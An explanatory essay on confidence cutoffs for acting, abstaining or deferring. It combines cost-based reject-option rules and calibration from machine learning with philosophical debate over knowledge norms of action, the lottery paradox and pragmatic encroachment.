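# When confidence above a cutoff licenses acting, abstaining or deferring

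## What a confidence cutoff is and where it comes from

A confidence cutoff is a level of confidence that a decider must reach before acting. Banks use one when they block a card payment as probably fraudulent, and civil courts use one when they ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A decider who falls below the cutoff abstains or defers to someone else. Engineers mostly study where to put the cutoff and how many mistakes are still made above it. Philosophers worry that a person can be highly confident, and even right, without knowing, and that having a proper reason for acting may require knowledge.

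Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, illustrate a decision of this kind with order 1182, a parcel that arrived damaged. GLiDE is a decision model, meaning a neural network that reads a request with a list of possible answers and returns one probability per answer. The output they want for order 1182 is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the complaint and 0.04 for asking for more information. What happens next depends on the shop's own software. If the shop has set a cutoff of 0.6, the software acts, and the customer gets the refund. If the cutoff is 0.9, two outcomes remain. The software can leave the request unanswered, which is abstention, or it can pass the request to a clerk, which is deferral. (Escalation as an item on the list is something else again: a high number there would mean confidence that a supervisor should see the case.)

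### The cutoff from costs

A cutoff of 0.9 looks arbitrary until someone puts prices on the outcomes. Suppose that a wrong answer costs W, abstaining costs A, a right answer costs nothing, and p is the probability that the answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, because the decider pays W only when the answer is wrong. Abstaining costs A whatever the truth. So answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

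(1 − p)W ≤ A, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − A/W.

With W = 10 and A = 1, the cutoff is 0.9. At p = 0.95, answering has an expected loss of 0.5 and abstaining has a loss of 1, so the decider should answer. At p = 0.8, the expected loss from answering is 2, so she should abstain. At exactly 0.9 the losses are equal and either choice is optimal, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

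Only the ratio of the two penalties matters. The cutoff is 1 if abstaining carries no penalty, so only certainty justifies answering, and 0 if abstaining is penalized as much as a mistake, so any guess is worth making. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a scoring rule encourages guessing in this way if it rewards correct answers and gives mistakes and abstentions the same score. Their own scoring rule removes the incentive. For a chosen cutoff τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a mistake −0.85. Subtracting 0.15 from all three scores gives penalties of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a mistake and 0.15 for abstaining, which again put the cutoff at 0.85.

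The idea comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated the problem as minimising expected risk, with weights fixed beforehand for the consequences of each decision. People usually cite his later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the optimum rule for rejecting an input and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the rule in its modern form. A wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The classifier outputs its most probable label if that label's probability exceeds 1 − c, and otherwise rejects the input. This is the formula above with W = 1 and A = c.

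A cutoff need not be high. When the only choices are "yes" and "no", and abstaining is not an option, Allahyar and colleagues give the cutoff for "yes" as the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a miss. If a missed fire is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound at a probability of 0.1, even though nobody would believe at that probability that there is a fire.

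The costs may also be hard to compare. A wrong diagnosis and an hour of a specialist's time are not measured in the same units, which Franc and colleagues mention as a practical obstacle. One solution is to set a tolerable error rate for the answered cases and answer as many as that rate allows. Another is to fix the share of cases to answer and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both methods give the same kind of strategy as the cost-based one. The system accepts cases below some level of risk, rejects those above it and, where necessary, decides borderline cases at random. So a system can have a good cutoff even if nobody has specified W and A.

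### Which probability?

The derivation used "the probability that the answer is right" without saying what that is. There are three serious candidates.

A credence is the decider's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The epistemic probability of a proposition is how likely it is given everything the decider knows, even if she hasn't worked out what that knowledge implies. The long-run frequency is the share of many similar cases in which the answer turns out right.

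Suppose a clerk, Ines, takes over order 1182 and must decide whether the parcel broke in transit. The photos look convincing, and she is 0.97 confident that it did. In the past, when she felt about that sure, the customer was telling the truth 92% of the time. But this morning she read in a memo that four in ten of this week's damage complaints from the same depot were false, backed by old photos that look just like real ones. She would remember the memo if asked, but she hasn't thought of it. Given everything she knows, including the memo, the probability that the parcel broke in transit is about 0.6. If the cutoff is 0.9, she should pay under a rule that uses her credence (0.97) or her track record (0.92), but not under one that uses the epistemic probability (0.6).

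The example also shows another problem with frequency. The 92% and the 60% are both frequencies, but the 92% describes the complaints Ines felt sure about, and the 60% describes the complaints from one depot in one week. This case has no single frequency until someone decides which group it belongs to.

Papers differ in which probability they use for p, the value compared with the cutoff. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) scores a right answer at +1, a wrong one at −λ and an abstention at 0, which puts the cutoff at λ/(1 + λ), or 0.9 when λ is 9. For p it uses the confidence that the language model states. This is the closest thing a model has to a reported credence, and it suits a test of whether the model's choices fit its stated confidence. Chow's rule, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues set it out, uses the probability of a label given the input, under the distribution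 that generates the data. This is much closer to a frequency. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes this probability is known, but a classifier has only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tests its proposals on remote-sensing images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors.

The usual check on such estimates is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%. To measure calibration, Allahyar and colleagues sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A bin of the cases where Ines felt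 0.97 sure would have a gap of five percentage points. The average gap for GLiDE V1.2 was 2.0% on a public leaderboard with hidden test questions.

That is a good result, but calibration is a property of a whole collection of answers, which leaves open whether 0.64 is the right number for order 1182. A clerk who rates every complaint 90% likely to be honest, in a year when 90% of complaints are honest, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one complaint from another. Terven and colleagues similarly note that their scoring rule gives a model an incentive to answer only above the cutoff, but does not ensure that the model's confidence matches its true probability of success.

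The rule only requires a confidence score to fall on the correct side of the cutoff. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of this branch of machine learning, count this as the main advantage of using a cutoff, since scores can be far off as probabilities and still sort every case correctly. This is welcome if the aim is to make good decisions without much effort, but a little alarming if the aim is to find out whether the decider knew what she was doing, because a score can also fall on the correct side by luck.

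### What knowledge adds

Philosophers do not equate knowledge with true, confident belief because such a belief can be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the standard example, which comes from Bertrand Russell. At noon, someone looks at a clock that reads noon, unaware that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, she has a decent reason for it, and she might well be 0.99 confident, which is enough to pass a cutoff of 0.9, but she does not know that it is noon.

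Sensitivity and safety are two proposed accounts of what she lacks. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, that is, if she does not hold it in theClosest situation to the actual one where it is false. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way, that is, if it is true in all the situations close to the actual one where she forms it that way. Her belief based on the clock is neither, because had it been five past twelve, she would have looked at the same hands and believed that it was noon.

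A belief can be sensitive without being safe, as in a case from Alvin Goldman. Mary has an unreliable thermometer, which happens to read her temperature correctly, at 38°C. Her belief that it is 38°C is sensitive because, in the nearest situation in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she never forms a belief about it. Her belief is not safe because, in another close situation, nobody interrupts her, the thermometer misreads and she believes the reading. A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. Most people's belief that they are not brains in vats is safe if no situation in which they are brains in vats is close. It is not sensitive, because a brain in a vat would still believe that it was not one.

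Philosophers disagree about how much error safety allows. Duncan Pritchard allows a few false beliefs in the more distant of the close situations. Timothy Williamson allows none, and he argues that being safe is different from being at low risk. Someone who is safe from each danger there is must be safe overall, but small risks add up, so ten independent risks of 1% make a combined risk of nearly 10%. If Williamson is right, raising a cutoff from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the risk without making the belief safe, because the remaining error may still occur in a close situation.

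If every outcome with a non-zero chance counted as close, hardly anyone would know anything about the future, so a defender of safety has to say which unlikely outcomes to ignore. Williamson admits that one cannot decide this without already having a view about whether the person knows. That seems acceptable in a philosophical account of a concept, but it makes safety hard to use as an independent check on a decision.

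The epistemic probability already depends on what the decider knows. Williamson equates a person's total evidence with her total knowledge. On that view, a false belief adds nothing to her evidence, however firmly she holds it.

### The rational choice and the proper reason

Does clearing the cutoff license acting? There are two questions here, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether acting is the rational choice. Leaving the memo aside, suppose Ines has a probability of 0.92 that the parcel broke in transit, on whichever interpretation of probability is correct. Paying has an expected cost of 0.8 and abstaining costs 1, so she should pay rather than abstain.

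The other question is whether she may treat "the parcel broke in transit" as her reason for paying. Under the knowledge norm of action, she may do so only if she knows it. This affects what she does next. Suppose that a phone call costing 0.5 would settle whether the parcel broke in transit. If she takes it as given that it did, paying has no expected cost and the call would waste money. If she takes it as only 92% likely, the call is worth making because it costs less than the 0.8 she would expect to lose by paying without it.

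She could fall back on a weaker reason, that the parcel very probably broke in transit. The fire alarm case can only work this way, because at 0.1 nobody can use "there is a fire" as a reason. But the norm applies to the weaker reason too, so she would have to know that a break is very probable, not merely feel sure of it. Falling back on probabilities moves the demand for knowledge to another proposition and does not obviously remove it.

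The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes two versions of this type of norm. Some philosophers hold only that knowledge is required, while others hold that it is also enough. The requirement alone is awkward because someone can act entirely reasonably and still break it. In the debate about assertion, where the idea is best worked out, defenders of the requirement say that a speaker who reasonably thought she knew has an excuse. Critics reply that this multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper. Anyone who thinks there is nothing left to criticise once Ines has made the cheaper choice can make the same reply.

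Abstaining and deferring are also choices, and they may need a licence as much as acting does. Someone who abstains because a probability is below 0.9 relies on a claim about that probability, just as someone who acts because it is above 0.9 does. A timid clerk whose credence is 0.7 when her evidence supports 0.95 leaves an honest customer without a refund, and her caution does not justify that. Terven and colleagues remark that a model can avoid all mistakes by declining every question, but it then provides no answers.

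The grounds for abstaining also differ between the two questions. Under the cost rule, one abstains when the expected loss from answering is too high. In conversation, people who feel poorly placed to answer a factual question tend to say "I don't know", and *Knowledge Norms* treats that habit as evidence that knowledge is what licenses a plain answer. A speaker with 0.95 confidence and a cutoff of 0.9 might therefore have to answer under the cost rule but decline under the knowledge standard. Deferring also assumes that the person who receives the case will handle it enough better to justify the time she spends on it.

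## Why near-certainty that a ticket will lose does not license selling it for a penny

Someone has paid a dollar for one of the 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a $5,000 prize. Before the draw, a stranger offers her a cent for it. She reasons that she should sell, because the ticket will lose and a cent is better than nothing. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, call this reasoning absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Yet her credence that the ticket will lose should be 0.9999, higher than the credence behind most sensible decisions, and if the ticket will lose, she is better off with the cent.

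Is the sale a mistake because she doesn't know that the ticket will lose, or because 0.9999 is too low? A Bayesian, who holds that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value given their credences, can say that it is too low. If p is her credence that the ticket will lose, keeping it is worth (1 − p) × $5,000 and selling it is worth $0.01. Selling pays only if

p > 1 − 0.01/5,000 = 0.999998.

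Selling the ticket for a penny makes sense only if its chance of winning is at most one in 500,000. That cutoff is set by costs, like those in the previous section, and 0.9999 confidence that the ticket will lose falls short of it, because it leaves one chance in 10,000 of winning. At those odds the ticket is worth 50 cents, fifty times the offer. So a Bayesian can explain why selling is a mistake without mentioning knowledge.

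### The knowledge norm of action

Hawthorne and Stanley do not dispute this sort of arithmetic, provided that the probabilities are epistemic. They think knowledge matters because she should sell only if the probability that the ticket will lose is 1, or fantastically close to it, and the only ready way to get such a probability is to know that the ticket will lose. But knowing isn't quite the only ready way. If the organisers sold a million tickets for the same prize, each would be worth half a cent, and she should take the cent without knowing how the draw will turn out.

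Their main proposal, the Action-Knowledge Principle, is the knowledge norm of action from the previous section. It limits what a person may use as a reason for acting. The ticket-holder doesn't know that her ticket will lose, so she may not treat that as a reason to sell it.

Under their Reason-Knowledge Principle, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for a p-dependent choice if and only if one knows p, so knowledge is sufficient as well as necessary. A choice is p-dependent if the best option supposing that p is true differs from the best option supposing that p is false. If p is "the ticket will lose", the choice about the cent is p-dependent, because she should sell a losing ticket and keep a winning one. The restriction to p-dependent choices excludes irrelevant knowledge, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings. "Appropriate" here means permitted, so nobody has to use everything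 she knows in every decision.

The principles come with the claim that anything a person knows has an epistemic probability of 1, since that probability already takes all her knowledge into account. If the ticket-holder had watched the draw and knew that her ticket had lost, she could ignore the possibility of a prize, and selling the ticket for a penny would be better than keeping it.

Their evidence for the norm is how people criticise one another. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent, even if it is safe and he feels very confident about it. A sous-chef told to take the cake out if it is done has done something wrong if he takes it out without knowing, even if it is done. Schwarz, in the 2007 blog post *Should one act only upon what one knows?*, suggests a more modest explanation, that "know" is a handy way to convey that somebody had good evidence.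 MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, doubts that the sous-chef is necessarily irrational. If an overcooked cake is much worse than an undercooked one, taking it out early is sensible. Both points seem right about what to do, but neither settles what can count as the cook's reason.

### Five dollars for a ticket worth two

Separating the two explanations requires a sale that is a good idea even though the seller doesn't know that her ticket will lose. In Hawthorne and Stanley's example, someone holds a ticket with an expected return of two dollars, a buyer offers five, and she sells it on the grounds that it will lose. Selling is correct, but Hawthorne and Stanley judge that "it will lose" is an unacceptable reason, even if the ticket does lose.

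A Bayesian has to approve of selling the ticket for five dollars, but she can also explain much of what seems wrong with the seller's reason. Someone who sells because the ticket "will lose" would also have accepted a dollar or a cent, since any price beats nothing. The seller was right to accept five dollars, but her reasoning ignored what the ticket is worth.

To test this, suppose the seller lets herself think "it will lose" only when the offer is above the ticket's expected return, and otherwise keeps in mind that it might win. She then never makes a bad sale. When she sells for five dollars because "it will lose", her reason sounds like a loose way of saying that five dollars is a good price. There is much less to criticise in this, although she knows no more about the draw than before.

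The seller's stated reason is still open to criticism. If she tells the buyer that she sold because the ticket was going to lose, he can reply that she didn't know that, and she will have to retreat to saying that it was probably going to lose. MacFarlane explains this by arguing that giving reasons is mainly a way of coordinating with other people, and that a reason has to be a fact, so offering one commits the speaker to its truth. He holds that the rationality of a choice depends instead on credences and values, so the seller's reason can be defective even if her choice is not.

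Hawthorne and Stanley pair the ticket case with one in which a doctor performs a risky but worthwhile operation, reasoning that the patient will not die. The doctor's reasoning seems much more clearly bad. But someone who takes the patient's survival as given also has no reason to warn the family or prepare for an emergency, so the Bayesian explanation becomes stronger too. The judgment that these are bad reasons therefore holds up, at least for people with ordinary habits. It is weaker evidence that the problem is a lack of knowledge, because the problem could almost as well be a lack of proper attention to the chance of being wrong.

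The most common objection to the norm is that people can break it while acting reasonably. Many philosophers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find nothing wrong with acting on a belief that is well supported but false, or true only by luck. Hawthorne and Stanley reply, as defenders of the norm for assertion do, that such a person has an excuse. In their example, a woman remarries five years after her husband goes missing in a war, reasonably assuming that he is dead. They think that when he comes back, he can fairly complain that she remarried without knowing. That may be so, but it is hard to tell whether he is objecting to her reasoning or only to how things turned out.

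Schwarz supports the objection with an example. Mary is looking for Fred in a park. She sees his friend Ted on the left, knows that the two are often there together, and turns left. Turning left is plainly rational, though she doesn't know that Fred is there. Stanley answers in the comments that Mary knows Fred is likely enough to be there, an appeal to known probabilities that the next section takes up. Another answer is that her reason is something she does know, that Ted is on the left and is often with Fred. In response, Schwarz supposes that the man is a stranger who looks exactly like Ted. Turning left is still the right decision, but Mary no longer knows that Ted is there, so a defender of the norm has to fall back on her knowledge of how things look to her. Schwarz argues that her evidence then justifies the turn, and that calling it knowledge adds little.

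### The Lockean thesis and the lottery paradox

If a high enough credence can license an action, perhaps it can also amount to a belief. On the Lockean thesis, to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it above some cutoff. On a more cautious version, it is rational to believe something outright, without a "probably", if and only if it is rational to have a high enough credence in it.

The lottery paradox threatens both versions. Suppose the cutoff is 0.99, inclusive. The ticket-holder's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.9999, so she believes that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. She also believes that one ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it. If she may combine her beliefs, she believes that every ticket will lose and that one will win, which is a contradiction.

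Her credences are consistent. Her credence that the first k tickets will all lose is 1 − k/10,000, which is exactly 0.99 for the first 100 tickets and drops below the cutoff when the 101st is added. A long enough conjunction of her beliefs therefore falls below the cutoff even though each belief passes it. Raising the cutoff doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a bigger lottery.

Williamson (2020) argues in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that even a cutoff of 1 is not high enough. In his example, Indira knows that a fair coin will be flipped infinitely many times. The probability of heads every time is 0, so her credence that tails will come up at least once is 1. But every other exact sequence of heads and tails also has probability 0. If she ruled out each sequence on that basis, she would rule out all of them, although she knows that one will occur.

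One way to keep the Lockean thesis is to deny that people may always combine their beliefs. This has a serious drawback, because much of reasoning consists of combining beliefs. Someone who believes "A or B" and "not A" can conclude B. But Williamson points out that someone with a credence of 0.8 in each premise can conclude only that her credence in B should be between 0.6 and 0.8.

Hannes Leitgeb proved that one can keep both if the possibilities are coarse enough. If the only question is whether ticket 1 will lose, there are two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, and a cutoff of 0.99 leads to no contradiction. If the question is which ticket will win, there are 10,000 equal possibilities, and the cutoff has to be above 0.9999 to avoid one. The ticket-holder then believes that ticket 1 will lose when she considers only that ticket, but not when she considers which ticket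 will win. MacFarlane calls the result important but isn't sure that it removes the tension.

Williamson rejects the Lockean thesis. His character Lottie has a ticket in a lottery like this one and knows that its chance of losing is 0.9999. She bets accordingly but, out of caution, forms no belief about whether it will lose. Then it wins. Williamson says that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, but would have been if she had believed that her ticket would lose. So her credence of 0.9999 was not a belief that it would lose.

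A Lockean could answer that Lottie did believe her ticket would lose, whatever she told herself, and was wrong. Ordinary language gives this answer some support. Williamson discusses an argument by Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre that the everyday word "believe" is weak, so that "Mary believes it's raining, but she's not sure" sounds fine. In that sense Lottie may well believe that her ticket will lose. Williamson thinks that the word is stronger in other contexts, as when a preacher tells his congregation to believe, and that the stronger state matters more for explaining action. On his account, to believe something outright is to be disposed to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. Lottie's premise is that the chance of losing is 0.9999, which does not support selling the ticket on the grounds that "a cent is better than nothing".

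This disposition comes in degrees, but those degrees are not credences. A person may be willing to rely on a proposition when little is at stake but not when a lot is. Lottie can have a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose and still be completely unwilling to rely on that proposition.

### The bank that may be closed on Saturday

The ticket-holder is nearly certain that the ticket will lose but doesn't know it. Philosophers also worry about the converse, knowledge that seems too weak to act on. Hannah stops at her bank on Friday afternoon to deposit a cheque. The queue is long, and she remembers that the bank was open last Saturday, so she considers coming back tomorrow. If little depends on the deposit, she should come back. If her whole life depends on making it before Monday, she should queue. People are also more inclined to say that she knows the bank will be open in the low-stakes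 version, although her memory is equally good in both.

Decision theory explains what she should do. Suppose that the probability of the bank being open on Saturday is 0.95 and that queueing is a loss of 1. If missing the deposit is a loss of 10, the expected loss from coming back is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.9, so she should come back. If missing it is a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50 and the cutoff is 0.999, so she should queue. This doesn't explain why people become less willing to say that she knows the bank will be open. In his comments on Schwarz's post, Stanley complains more generally that decision theory cannot explain why people use the word "know" to appraise actions at all.

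Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath connect the two judgments with a principle that Hawthorne and Stanley quote and criticise. If someone knows p, it is rational for her to prefer one option to another exactly when that preference is rational on the supposition that p. Supposing that the bank will be open, Hannah should prefer coming back to queuing. When the stakes are high, she should in fact prefer to queue, so by this principle she does not know that the bank will be open. When the stakes are low, she should prefer to come back with or without the supposition, so the principle allows that she knows. Fantl and McGrath's later work includes a similar principle about inquiry, that someone who knows p may properly stop looking into whether p. This also implies that Hannah does not know when the stakes are high, since she should check the opening hours if her life depends on them.

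Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something, even when her evidence stays the same. Fantl and McGrath explain Hannah's lack of knowledge by the fact that waiting would be irrational. Hawthorne and Stanley are sympathetic to pragmatic encroachment, but they think the explanation runs the other way, and that waiting is irrational because she does not know.

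The reversal sounds right for the lottery, where the ticket-holder doesn't know the ticket will lose, whatever the price. It is less convincing for the bank case, whose two versions differ only in how bad a mistake would be. If Hannah has lost her knowledge, the higher stakes must be responsible. But the higher stakes already make waiting irrational by raising the expected loss, so her ignorance seems unnecessary to the explanation.

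Hawthorne and Stanley also object that the principle gives no ground for criticising the five-dollar sale, since the seller should prefer to sell both in fact and assuming the ticket will lose. They further object that Fantl and McGrath say a person can know things that have a probability below 1, which makes it difficult to combine pieces of knowledge.

Suppose doing something is worth £19 to a man but may break two laws, each with a £10 fine. (The £19 is an illustration, as Hawthorne and Stanley do not give a value.) He is 0.9 confident that each law is in force and 0.8 confident that both are. His expected fines are £18, so he should go ahead. If he supposes that either law is in force, his expected fines rise to about £18.89, and he should still go ahead. If he supposes that both are, the fines total £20, and he should not. His preferences therefore pass the test for each law separately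 but fail it for the two together. So he could know that each law is in force and yet be unable to know that both are, even after deducing it. This cannot happen if whatever is known has probability 1, because the conjunction of two propositions with probability 1 also has probability 1.

Stakes may not be what changes people's judgments about knowledge. Jonathan Schaffer describes a man, Sam, for whom little depends on his bank deposit. Sam's car breaks down beside the bank, and he dozes for an hour when he could easily have read the hours on the door. In another version, Sam's whole financial future depends on the deposit, but he has to rush off to buy his wife a present before the shops close. Schaffer thinks the dozing Sam does not know that the bank will be open and the rushing Sam does, because doubts are salient only in the first case. Stanley replies that stakes, as he defines them,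 depend on whether the proposition makes a difference to the choice between the options a person has at the time. Whether the bank will be open makes a difference to the Sam who could easily check, but not to the Sam who has to leave anyway. This definition rescues the theory, but it means that "high stakes" no longer refers to having a lot to lose.

Stakes might instead affect belief. John Harsanyi, whom MacFarlane quotes, describes treating it as practically certain for years that his neighbor owns the house next door, but no longer doing so when he thinks of buying it. Williamson's account fits this well, because a belief strong enough for small talk may be too weak for a purchase.

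MacFarlane doubts that higher stakes have to change what someone believes. In his example, a man believes he can walk along a plank to his lunch. His credence is 0.99, lunch is worth 1, and going without is worth −1. If the plank crosses a shallow ditch, falling is also worth −1, so crossing has an expected value of 0.98 and he should cross. If it crosses a deep chasm, falling is worth −1,000, so crossing has an expected value of −9.01. That is worse than going without lunch, so he should stay put, though he still believes he would get across.

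### Acting on knowledge when mistakes are expensive

Anyone who holds that stakes don't affect whether a person knows something has to explain how a person can know something and still be right not to act on it. *How to act on what you know* (Heil 2024) uses a case from Baron Reed. A researcher asks you when Julius Caesar was born. You get a jelly bean if you answer correctly, an extremely painful electric shock if you answer wrongly, and nothing if you stay silent. You know that the answer is 100 BC, but you are confident rather than absolutely certain, so answering seems foolish.

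Heil gives the jelly bean a value of 1 and the shock a value of −1,000. If knowledge carries probability 1, the expected value of answering is 1 and that of staying silent is 0, so you should answer. Heil calls this view of knowledge Basic Infallibilism and rejects it because it implies that you should answer.

Hawthorne and Stanley foresaw this difficulty and suggest that knowledge may vanish when the stakes go up, but they concede that this doesn't help with lopsided bets for tiny stakes, such as three dollars against a million-millionth of a penny. They also suggest that someone who knows can be right to accept a bet, even though accepting it reveals a worrying readiness to take similar bets when she merely thinks she knows. This resembles the Bayesian's account of the five-dollar sale, which faults the seller's general habit. If a bad habit can explain discomfort with a bet that breaks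 no norm, it can also explain discomfort with the sale.

Williamson and Moritz Schulz have tried a different repair, which Heil calls Sophisticated Infallibilism. On this view, when the stakes are high, you should use only especially secure knowledge, such as things you know that you know. What you know about Caesar's birth year probably wouldn't qualify, so its probability would fall below 1 and you should keep quiet.

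Heil objects that this demands too much security about things that don't matter. In his example, Ronda is choosing between a beautiful campsite far away and a dull one near home. She knows, though only barely, that she packed a hundred small items, and she knows more securely that the cat feeder is on. If the feeder is off and she goes to the far site, the cat will die, which has a value of −5,000. At the level of security that a cat's life requires, Heil puts the probability at 0.7 for each item and 0.99 for the feeder. A packed item is worth 15 at the far site and 10 near home, and a missing one −20 and −5. The far site is then worth 100 × (0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 20) − 0.01 × 5,000 = 400, and the near one, where she can look in on the cat, is worth 550. So she should stay near home, which seems wrong. If she takes the packing as given and keeps the 0.99 for the feeder, the far site comes out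 ahead by 1,450 to 1,000. The mistake is to hold small items like the coffee and the plush toy to the level of security that the cat's life requires.

Heil also considers combining ordinary knowledge with Sarah Moss's thesis that credences can be knowledge. On this view, which he calls Dual Infallibilism, one relies on ordinary knowledge when the stakes are low and on a known credence when they are high. With a known credence of 0.9 in the date, answering has an expected value of 0.9 − 100 = −99.1. Heil agrees with the verdict but objects that the view gives no guidance for middling stakes and requires people to have two kinds of knowledge when they may have only one.

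His own proposal, Flexible Fallibilism, lets people rely on what they know to different degrees. Someone who knows p gives it a weight μ and works out the probability of any other proposition X as

μ × P(X given p) + (1 − μ) × P(X given not-p).

When little is at stake, μ is 1 and she ignores the possibility of error. When a lot depends on p, μ is the probability that she knows p. With μ at 0.9, the expected value of answering the question about Caesar is again −99.1. Ronda can use a μ of 1 for the packing and a lower μ for the feeder.

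The proposal gets the cases right, but its weight for high stakes is odd. Heil treats a 0.1 chance that you don't know Caesar's birth year as a 0.1 chance that you are wrong about it. The chance that you are wrong may be smaller, because a person can fail to know something that is true.

More importantly, you keep quiet because of the 0.9. Heil considers the rival view that people should use epistemic probabilities directly and simplify when they can. He replies that knowledge marks which propositions they may treat as certain when little is at stake. That would give knowledge a role, though a smaller one than licensing action. People would still need to tell when to stop simplifying, a problem MacFarlane raises against a related theory, on which beliefs exist to simplify decisions. The man on the plank has to notice that the ditch has become a chasm and that falling is now too great a risk,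 which he can hardly do without some sense of how likely he is to fall. MacFarlane compares him to a parent who lets a teenager drive but has to watch the road the whole time, ready to take over.

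## Choosing a road on a known probability

A woman is driving to a restaurant and comes to a fork in the road. She thinks the restaurant is somewhat more likely to be on the left than on the right. She has no map, no phone signal, and nobody to ask. She should go left, even though she doesn't know the restaurant is there.

This looks like a counterexample to the knowledge norm of action. Hawthorne and Stanley credit the objection to Stephen Schiffer. In his example, Jane takes an umbrella because she is 0.4 confident that it will rain. She doesn't know that it will rain, and at 0.4 she doesn't even believe it. But taking the umbrella is sensible, and decision theory explains why, seemingly without appealing to knowledge. If carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 5, going without it has an expected loss of 2, which is worse than carrying it.

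### Knowing what is likely

Hawthorne and Stanley agree that the driver should go left. They deny only that she may treat "the restaurant is on the left" as her reason. She knows that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, and that can be her reason. Stanley had earlier made the same point about buying lottery tickets. A buyer who has to defend her purchase will say that she has a chance of winning, and she knows that she does.

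The probability here is epistemic. Stanley has to use the same notion in his answer about Mary, who turns left in the park to look for Fred. Schwarz used "chance" to mean credence because people usually don't know the objective chances. Epistemic probability is more accessible to Mary than objective chance because it depends only on what she knows.

On most days, anyone can know that there is some chance of rain, and that is no reason to carry an umbrella. Jane's reason has to be that rain is likely enough to justify the trouble, which with the losses above means a probability of at least 0.2. So her reason is already a claim about a cutoff. It also leads to different behaviour from the belief that it will rain. Hawthorne and Stanley point out that someone who believed it would rain might cancel the walk, while someone who thinks rain fairly likely goes out with an umbrella. Alexander Jackson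 argues on this basis that Schiffer has no counterexample, because Jane never treats "it will rain" as a reason.

In another of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples, Hannah follows a hunch about which street a restaurant is on, and her friend Sarah complains that Hannah didn't know it was there. If knowing a probability is enough, Hannah can answer that she knew it was reasonably likely, which may seem too generous. But Hannah, unlike the driver, could have asked someone. If asking has a loss of 1 and walking down the wrong street has a loss of 5, she should ask unless the probability is at least 0.8, whereas the driver can act on anything above 0.5.

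Hawthorne and Stanley add that in everyday life it is hard to become nearly certain where a restaurant is without knowing where it is. So if Hannah didn't know, the probability was likely well below 1. That seems right, but it also helps the Bayesian, who can say that Sarah mentions knowledge only because not knowing is a good sign that the probability was too low.

### Three out of five people pointed left

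David Chalmers raised a different worry. When the driver knows where the restaurant is, her reason is a fact about the restaurant, but when she is slightly less well informed, it becomes a fact about her own knowledge. It would be strange if a little doubt so completely changed what her reason is about.

In reply, Hawthorne and Stanley suppose that the driver has asked five people for directions and three of them pointed left, which might give a probability of 0.6 that the restaurant is on the left. She could turn left because the restaurant is more likely to be there. She could equally well turn left because three out of five people pointed that way, which is a fact about other people, not about probabilities. Hawthorne and Stanley claim that plainer facts of this kind are available whenever someone properly acts on a known probability.

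This also accounts for deciders who have no concept of chance. Schiffer objected that animals and small children can act sensibly on partial beliefs without being able to think of anything as probable. A child who saw most people point left can go left for that reason. Hawthorne and Stanley suspect that the problem is rarer than it looks, since people say "it's likely" without having studied probability, much as they talk about water without knowing what it is made of. They also warn that we can predict what ordinary artefacts will do by ascribing partial beliefs and desires to them, but this doesn't show that the artefacts have reasons for acting.

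The reply works for the fork, where the driver needs only a comparison and a majority provides one. It works less well for a high cutoff, because a plain fact doesn't include a probability. Suppose nine out of ten people pointed left and this makes the probability 0.9. If the cutoff is 0.95, the driver shouldn't go. If she goes because nine out of ten pointed left, she hasn't violated the Action-Knowledge Principle, since she knows where they pointed. Her mistake is in the step from that fact to the decision. The principle restricts what she may reason from, so someone who relies on plain facts can comply with it and still misjudge whether the probability is high enough.

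### When the driver cannot quite tell the probability

Suppose she does want to use the number. Under the knowledge norm, "the probability is at least t" can be her reason only if she knows it, so being above the cutoff is not enough. Hawthorne and Stanley accept this. They say that if a probability of 0.5 makes one contract better than another, the 0.5 is a reason to choose that contract, but it cannot be *your* reason unless you know about it.

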